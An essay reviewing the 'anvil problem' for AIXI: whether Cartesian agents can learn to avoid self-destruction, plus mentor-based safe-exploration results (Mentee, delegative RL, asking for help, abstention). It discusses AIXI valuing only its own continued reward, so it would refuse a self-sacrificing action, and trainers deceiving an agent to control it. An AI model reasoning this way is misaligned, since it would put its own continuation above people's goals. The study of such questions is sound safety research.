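AIXI may still die before it stops exploring, since it explores most when it knows least. Suppose we move some of the 50% probability for "never pays" to the possibility that the first press of the second button kills the agent. Pressing early is still better than never pressing unless the probability of death is above about 19%. A longer horizon would barely help, because it raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. AIXI's restraint protects it only from dangers to which its prior assigns enough probability.

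### Ignorance or a bad prior

V_V argued in the comments on an earlier post of Bensinger's that the anvil problem has nothing to do with whether an agent can represent itself. An agent has to learn because its model is inaccurate, and if some actions are irreversible, it may take one before its model improves. The anonymous specialist agreed that the danger does not depend on whether an agent knows its own algorithm. The results about traps support them, because neither the two-button case nor the theorem about curiosity depends on how an agent models itself. A naturalized agent that met the same conditions would therefore fare no better.

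Hutter's first AIXI paper used a heaven-and-hell example to show that no universal guarantee was possible. A commenter in the same debate was therefore unfair to him in complaining that the early AIXI papers had sidestepped the problem by assuming ergodicity.

Bensinger still replies that AIXI errs because of its prior as well as its lack of data. To separate the two causes, he uses AIMU, a hypothetical agent that knows the true environment from the start and so makes no mistakes from ignorance. AIXI starts without this knowledge, but it is meant to make mistakes only where its data are inadequate. He thinks the distinction matters because designers might be able to remove a bias, even though they can never eliminate ignorance.

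We can test both positions on two robots with identical histories. Each expects to earn another 1,000 units if it lives, and somebody offers each 0.5 units to drop the anvil on the metal case. The naturalized robot assumes that some object computes its choices and that it will end if that object breaks. So far it has only sorted blocks, and it thinks any of 10,000 objects in the building could be that object. The Cartesian robot is AIXI, and its program for a fatal anvil is 12 bits longer than its program for a harmless one.

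Both robots then study a wiring diagram, check parts of it against the movement of their arms, and conclude that the case produces the commands. From this, the naturalized robot learns which object's destruction would end it, with a probability of 99%. The Cartesian robot also benefits. Suppose 6 of its 12 extra bits were needed to pick out the case. Every program that predicts its percepts well must now describe the case anyway, so adding a fatal ending takes only the other 6 bits.

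| What the robots know | Naturalized robot: probability of death, expected loss | Cartesian robot: probability of death, expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Block sorting only | 0.01%, 0.1 | 0.024%, 0.24 |
| Block sorting and the diagram | 99%, 990 | 1.5%, 15 |

Before they see the diagram, both robots accept the offer of 0.5 and die. V_V is right about this case, since the naturalized robot knows that it is a physical thing and destroys itself anyway. Once they have seen the diagram, both refuse. But if the offer rises to 20, the naturalized robot still refuses and the Cartesian robot accepts, although both have seen the same things.

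That difference is what Bensinger means by a bias. If 1,000 robots of each kind received diagrams that were 99% reliable, the anvil would kill about 990 of each. The naturalized robots' estimate matches that figure and the Cartesian robots' is far below it, so lack of data cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap depends on the invented 6 bits. Without those extra bits, the Cartesian robot would put the probability of death at a half and turn down any offer below 500.

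The naturalized robot's advantage in this example comes from its designers, who gave it the belief that it would end if it broke the object that computes it. The robot has never broken that object, so nothing in its own history confirms the belief. Its reasoning is very close to how V_V thinks people reason, by combining an innate concept of being dead with what they learn about how their bodies work. Bensinger and V_V both want an agent that starts with a general idea of its own death and learns from experience what would cause it. They disagree about whether giving an agent that idea requires replacing AIXI's framework or only adjusting its prior. V_V expected self-representation to be the easier problem once designers had dealt with traps.

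Calling a prior biased also requires a standard for a correct one, and the theory of AIXI does not provide that standard. One proposed measure of intelligence adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Leike and Hutter show that if the weights come from a universal prior other than AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while any computable policy can be made to score close to the maximum. The two-robot comparison avoids this difficulty only by assuming a world like ours, where crushed computers stop working. Bensinger's charge of bias is reasonable in such a world, but it is limited to a particular prior and that kind of world.

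### What would count as a conception of death

Bensinger conceded that his criticism fails if AIXI eventually develops a concept of death. The key question for him was whether AIXI ever becomes a consistently rational agent. Elsewhere in the comments he was less cautious, saying that AIXI can never accurately model how injuries affect its mind, even with unlimited computing power and representative data.

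Whether AIXI meets his condition depends on what a conception of death has to include. Bensinger set a demanding standard in his exchange with Cyan. He said that a naturalized agent can consider a world that carries on without it, whereas AIXI, when it considers a program that halts, is predicting that everything ends, itself included. Cyan answered that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that model whole universes, and that these can certainly include states in which the agent does not exist.

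The disagreement matters little for AIXI's own choices. AIXI maximizes only its own reward, so it assigns the same value to a world that ends and a world that continues without it. The disagreement would matter for an agent whose goals were supposed to include what happens after its death. V_V gave the example of an AI that crashes its spaceship into an asteroid to save the Earth. With ordinary positive rewards, AIXI would refuse no matter how well it understood the collision, because it would receive no reward afterwards.

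To avoid the anvil, AIXI doesn't have to meet Bensinger's standard. It only has to assign a high enough probability to its experience ending when the case breaks. The wiring diagram raised that probability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AIXI can never learn such things. But nobody has shown how high a real AIXI's estimate would be.

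## Learning from other agents' deaths and from a supervisor

A robot might learn that a falling anvil would destroy it by watching one destroy another robot, or by taking advice from someone who knows. People learn about death in both ways. Bensinger thinks AIXI cannot learn from the deaths of others, and AIXI's defenders have mostly hoped that a supervisor could teach it to avoid such dangers.

### Watching another machine die

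Bensinger thinks of himself as "one mind among many". He can see other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes him. By studying other brains, he could predict something about a hallucinogen he has never tried. He says AIXI can't reason this way because no agent like AIXI appears in its own hypothesis class. AIXItl is computable but too large to fit among the programs it considers. Two identical AIXIs could therefore meet without either fully understanding the other, or learning anything directly about its own computations from the other's.

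The commenter matheist doubted this and suggested that the engineers could let two such agents wiggle their arms in front of mirrors, with a smiley face that lights up at each reward, and then put them in a room together. Matheist added that many people believe they are Cartesian and still generalise from others. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that the survivor's own inputs continue after its twin dies, and that the survivor receives the death as one more percept of the same kind as the rest.

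matheist then proposed a stronger version. Several copies of AIXItl share a room, perhaps for years, and each has a jack through which it can read the others' observations and rewards. The simplest programs that predict both its own percepts and its neighbours' might compute them all in the same way. Somebody then drops an anvil on one machine. The others plug into it, read garbage, and decide to stay away from anvils.

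cromulented's objection asks too much of the evidence. Nobody's inputs end because someone else has died, so if this prevented AIXI from learning about death, it would prevent people too. The missing model of the twin also matters less than it seems to. A spectator can learn that chess grandmasters stop playing when they die without being able to predict any of their moves. Xia makes a similar point in the dialogue, that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one.

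It is harder for the agent to draw conclusions about its own signals from those of its neighbours. Suppose robot A shares a warehouse with a hundred identical robots and can read all their inputs. The probability that an anvil would silence A's own channel is then the probability that the next crushed machine goes silent, multiplied by the probability that A's channel follows the same rule as its neighbours'. By Laplace's rule of succession, the first probability is 80% after three crushed machines have gone silent and 99% after 98.

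A starts only 1% sure that its channel obeys the shared rule. The engineers then run harmless tests on A, such as covering its camera or unplugging its microphone, and each time A's channel changes just as its neighbours' channels did. If programs with a separate rule for A's channel give each result a probability of 1/2, each test doubles the odds of the shared rule. Ten tests raise the shared rule's probability from 1% to 91%.

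| What A has seen | Next crushed machine goes silent | A's channel obeys the same rule | An anvil would silence A's channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 machines crushed, no tests on A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 98 machines crushed, no tests on A | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 machines crushed, 10 tests on A | 80% | 91% | 73% |
| 98 machines crushed, 10 tests on A | 99% | 91% | 90% |

A learns from the deaths what an anvil does to a machine, and from the harmless tests that its own percepts come from such a machine. It never needs to believe "I am one of these". Even the top row may be enough to protect it. If A expects to earn another 1,000 units, a 0.8% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 8 units, so A would refuse an offer of 0.5 units to drop an anvil on itself.

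A program could still apply the shared rule to A, except that crushing A does no harm. No test that A survives can refute that program. But the exemption now takes extra bits to write, because the shared rule already covers crushing. When AIXI had only a wiring diagram, the fatal ending needed the extra bits. If the exemption takes 10 bits, a program that includes it gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that applies the shared rule without exception. The exemption may take fewer bits because, as itaibn0 observed, every program already has to single out AIXI's own machine.

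matheist's experiment depends on what the garbage looks like. If a dead line reads as static that averages a higher reward than A now earns, A has a reason to envy the crushed machine, so the engineers should make dead lines read as zero. The jack also shows only what reaches the dead machine's wires. Many people have seen corpses and still expect to go on living somewhere else.

Twins are much less useful for teaching AIXI about damage to its reasoning. Suppose the robot knows which of two doors leads to a reward of 100, but could earn 10 more by first walking through a magnetic field that wipes its memory of the doors. It watches fifty twins walk through the field, and half of them then choose the wrong door. Each twin opened the door it chose, so the robot learns that the doors work normally and that those twins chose badly. Because AIXI plans as though it will always choose well, it still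 expects 110. Bensinger's claim is therefore stronger for drugs and brain damage than for death.

### What watchful parents add

Bensinger argued that people avoid dropping anvils on their heads partly because they are naturalized reasoners. Cyan replied that his children had needed their parents to keep them from making such mistakes. Bensinger agreed, and said that a naturalized design may be necessary for reasoning about changes to oneself but may not be sufficient, because the agent also needs large and representative data. A young naturalized agent would therefore also need supervision.

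One of the anonymous AIXI specialists proposed teaching AIXI as adults teach children. Its trainers would punish or deceive it when it came near anything dangerous, and might later teach it to do some dangerous things safely. The specialist thought this might be easier than raising a teenager, since AIXI explores no more than is rational, but very hard to keep up for long. The trainers might keep control until AIXI had settled on a view of the world that fit everything it had seen but would have predicted wrongly if it had acted differently. Wyeth's guided early phase, in which engineers teach AIXI about the world before giving it powerful limbs, doesn't rely on deception.

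Parents can't watch a child forever. Cohen and colleagues end their paper on curiosity by saying that childhood is supposed to give her beliefs accurate enough that she will never mistake a deadly unknown for a safe one. They suggest that researchers may need more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. Their agent, Mentee, addresses one part of that theory, when to let somebody else decide.

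### A mentor who does the exploring

Mentee considers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so its hypothesis class is about as broad as AIXI's. It also considers a range of policies its mentor might be following. At each step it either lets the mentor act or chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The more it expects to learn by following the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to let the mentor act.

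Mentee's requests for help become rare because it starts with finite uncertainty. If it has 20 bits to learn and learns at least 0.1 bits on average from each useful lesson, it can expect at most 200 such lessons. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to 0. They also prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position. The reward result assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't keep extending how far ahead it looks.

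The mentor need not be an expert. In the experiment on a grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 7% of steps and earned more than it did. But the mentor must reliably avoid the dangers the designers worry about, since a mentor who drops the anvil while in charge destroys the agent.

This protects Mentee while the mentor is acting, but much less when Mentee acts for itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself through poor generalisation while pursuing reward. Their performance guarantee would not count this as a failure. If Mentee drops the anvil at step 100 and earns nothing afterwards, a mentor who took over the destroyed agent would also earn nothing, so Mentee's performance would still match the mentor's.

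Mentee's rule for when to ask its mentor also works badly for the anvil. A careful mentor never drops an anvil on the metal case. Once Mentee is sure of that, it expects to learn nothing about anvils by deferring, so its doubts about them no longer prompt it to ask. It also doesn't treat the mentor's caution as evidence of danger, because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. After watching the mentor refuse a thousand times to drop the anvil, Mentee would think the anvil no more dangerous than before, whereas a child who saw her parents do this would suspect they had a reason.

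Mentee then decides about the anvil as AIXI would. If its program for a fatal anvil is 12 bits longer than its program for a harmless one, it accepts the 0.5 units and dies. Mentee behaved better on the grid partly because its prior gave traps enough weight to make squares nobody had visited unattractive.

### Copying only what the mentor has done

Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 paper "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" uses a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor never drops an anvil on the case, the agent never does either, regardless of its prior beliefs about anvils.

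The agent can still outperform its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, it approaches the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. If a human mentor sorts blocks clumsily 95% of the time and skilfully the other 5%, the agent can learn to use only the skilful moves. But if the mentor mistakes a deadly action for a safe one and takes it, the rule does not protect the agent.

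Kosoy's result assumes that the world has a finite number of states, which the agent can recognise, and that the agent chooses among a finite number of hypotheses. The bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. If each possible camera picture counted as a separate state, there would be far too many states for the bound to be useful, and the robot would almost never see the same picture twice.

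### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, uses a measure of similarity between states instead of requiring them to be identical. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its probability of surviving the whole run. It never observes these chances. When it asks for help, a mentor shows it what to do in the current situation without explaining why.

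The agent can use old advice because of an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, repeating it in a similar one increases the risk by no more than a constant times the distance between the two situations. If the constant is 0.01 per metre, following advice from two metres away adds at most two percentage points of risk.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose a robot works in a corridor with 10,000 sections. In each section one side is safe, while the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of destroying the robot at each step, and nothing about one section indicates which side is safe in another. The robot takes a million steps at random places and asks its mentor about 1,000 of the sections. In the other 9,000 it can only guess, so it is on the wrong side for about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000,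 although the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove more generally that, in the worst case, any agent whose requests for help shrink toward zero as a share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run.

They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. No such class includes every way of assigning safe sides to the sections of an endlessly subdivided corridor. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, under which it also occasionally asks the mentor questions. Before it acts, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help.

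With this assumption, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's tends to 0 as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. Plaut and colleagues later gave a version that guarantees fewer requests in long runs, although its bound on the additional risk shrinks more slowly. They also extended the method to agents that have to earn reward, comparing the agent with a mentor who starts the run in the same state, so fatal mistakes count. If the mentor would earn 0.5 per step for 10,000 steps and the agent dies after step 100, the agent has lost 4,950, whereas by Mentee's standard it would have lost nothing.

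The rates are slow when situations differ in many ways. Under the later version's bound, to halve the share of steps on which the agent asks, a run must be about 16 times as long if one number describes each situation, and about four million times as long if it takes ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real robot might do much better.

The agent is only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so an agent that merely matches it is still likely to meet disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say it may be better to abandon the application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

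The similarity assumption is hard to satisfy with the anvil. Suppose the mentor has shown the robot how to put the anvil down on a bench five centimetres from the case. If the robot measures similarity by the position of its arm and treats anything within ten centimetres as familiar, it may let go of the anvil above the edge of the case without asking. The threshold is smaller for longer runs, but the robot already needs a smaller one in this run. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. They answer that in a good description of the X-rays, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would not count as similar.

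The robot doesn't have to know that description, but it needs a way to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. For the anvil, that measure has to place "above the case" far from "beside the case", so whoever supplies it gives the robot part of the knowledge it lacked. This is still easier than Xia's proposals to edit the prior, because the supplier doesn't have to mention death or list the dangers.

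### When nobody answers

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and let the agent decline to act. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier. That policy does well in familiar situations, but elsewhere it can earn at most 1 and may lose any amount. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent then does not learn what the policy would have earned.

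They assume that the policy's reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If it can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, then three units from the most familiar situation the policy can lose at most 3 units of reward. The agent can therefore limit how much reward a trial could lose before making it. It acts only within a trusted region, which is larger for longer runs, and avoids places where its evidence already shows that acting is harmful. For situations drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its average lost reward per step tends to 0, although this again takes far longer when situations differ in many ways.

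Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is sometimes necessary and sometimes not enough. If the average distance between new situations and familiar ones is infinite, an agent that always acts at the first step may have an infinite expected loss. To see why caution may not be enough, suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and every situation is 1,000 units from anything familiar. It might lose 999 by trying once, but if it never acts, it may miss a reward of 1 at every step. It can't find out which is true without risking a large loss, so no algorithm can guarantee a small one.

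An agent like this would handle the anvil well if leaving it on the floor counts as abstaining. The mountain-rescue robot is worse off, because standing still on loose rock may not be safe. The agent also still needs other people's knowledge. Before it starts work, somebody has to give it a policy that already works in familiar situations and tell it that abstaining is safe.

### Whether needing help proves the critics right

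None of these guarantees requires the agent to be naturalized. Mentee treats the world as something that receives actions and returns percepts, as AIXI does, and the other agents also choose actions in a world outside their own reasoning. The mentor can know what the metal case contains even if the agent knows only that it should ask before crushing the case, or that it has never seen the mentor crush it.

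The proofs also assume that nothing damages the agent's reasoning. If a magnet overwrote the robot's record of the mentor's advice, the robot might treat a deadly situation as one it had already asked about. The mentor could warn it about the magnet beforehand, but only if the robot found the situation unfamiliar enough to ask and the mentor recognised the danger.

Bensinger accepts that supervision can keep a Cartesian agent safe, but objects that it would take a great deal of improvised supervision and punishment, which would limit the agent's ability to adapt better than humans do. The reader who thought a foolish AIXI would only waste money replied that he didn't see why safety training would limit intelligence. The formal results support this reader for ordinary work, since Kosoy's agent can come to outperform its mentor and Mentee did so on the grid. Bensinger's worry is more serious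 for dangers that the mentor has not foreseen. Kosoy's agent avoids those only if the mentor happens to avoid them, and Mentee has to rely on its own prior.

Critics are right that a Cartesian agent cannot count on learning to avoid every fatal mistake alone, but neither can a naturalized agent. Plaut and colleagues use the problem of the two buttons, where no agent can do better than guess, to justify the mentor. A naturalized agent may still need less help. Telling it that the case holds its computer gives it a reason to protect the case from anvils, acid and magnets. A Cartesian agent may need a separate lesson about each, unless it has already learnt, perhaps from watching other machines break, that whatever wrecks a computer also cuts off its signals. None of these theorems measures how much less help a naturalized agent would need.
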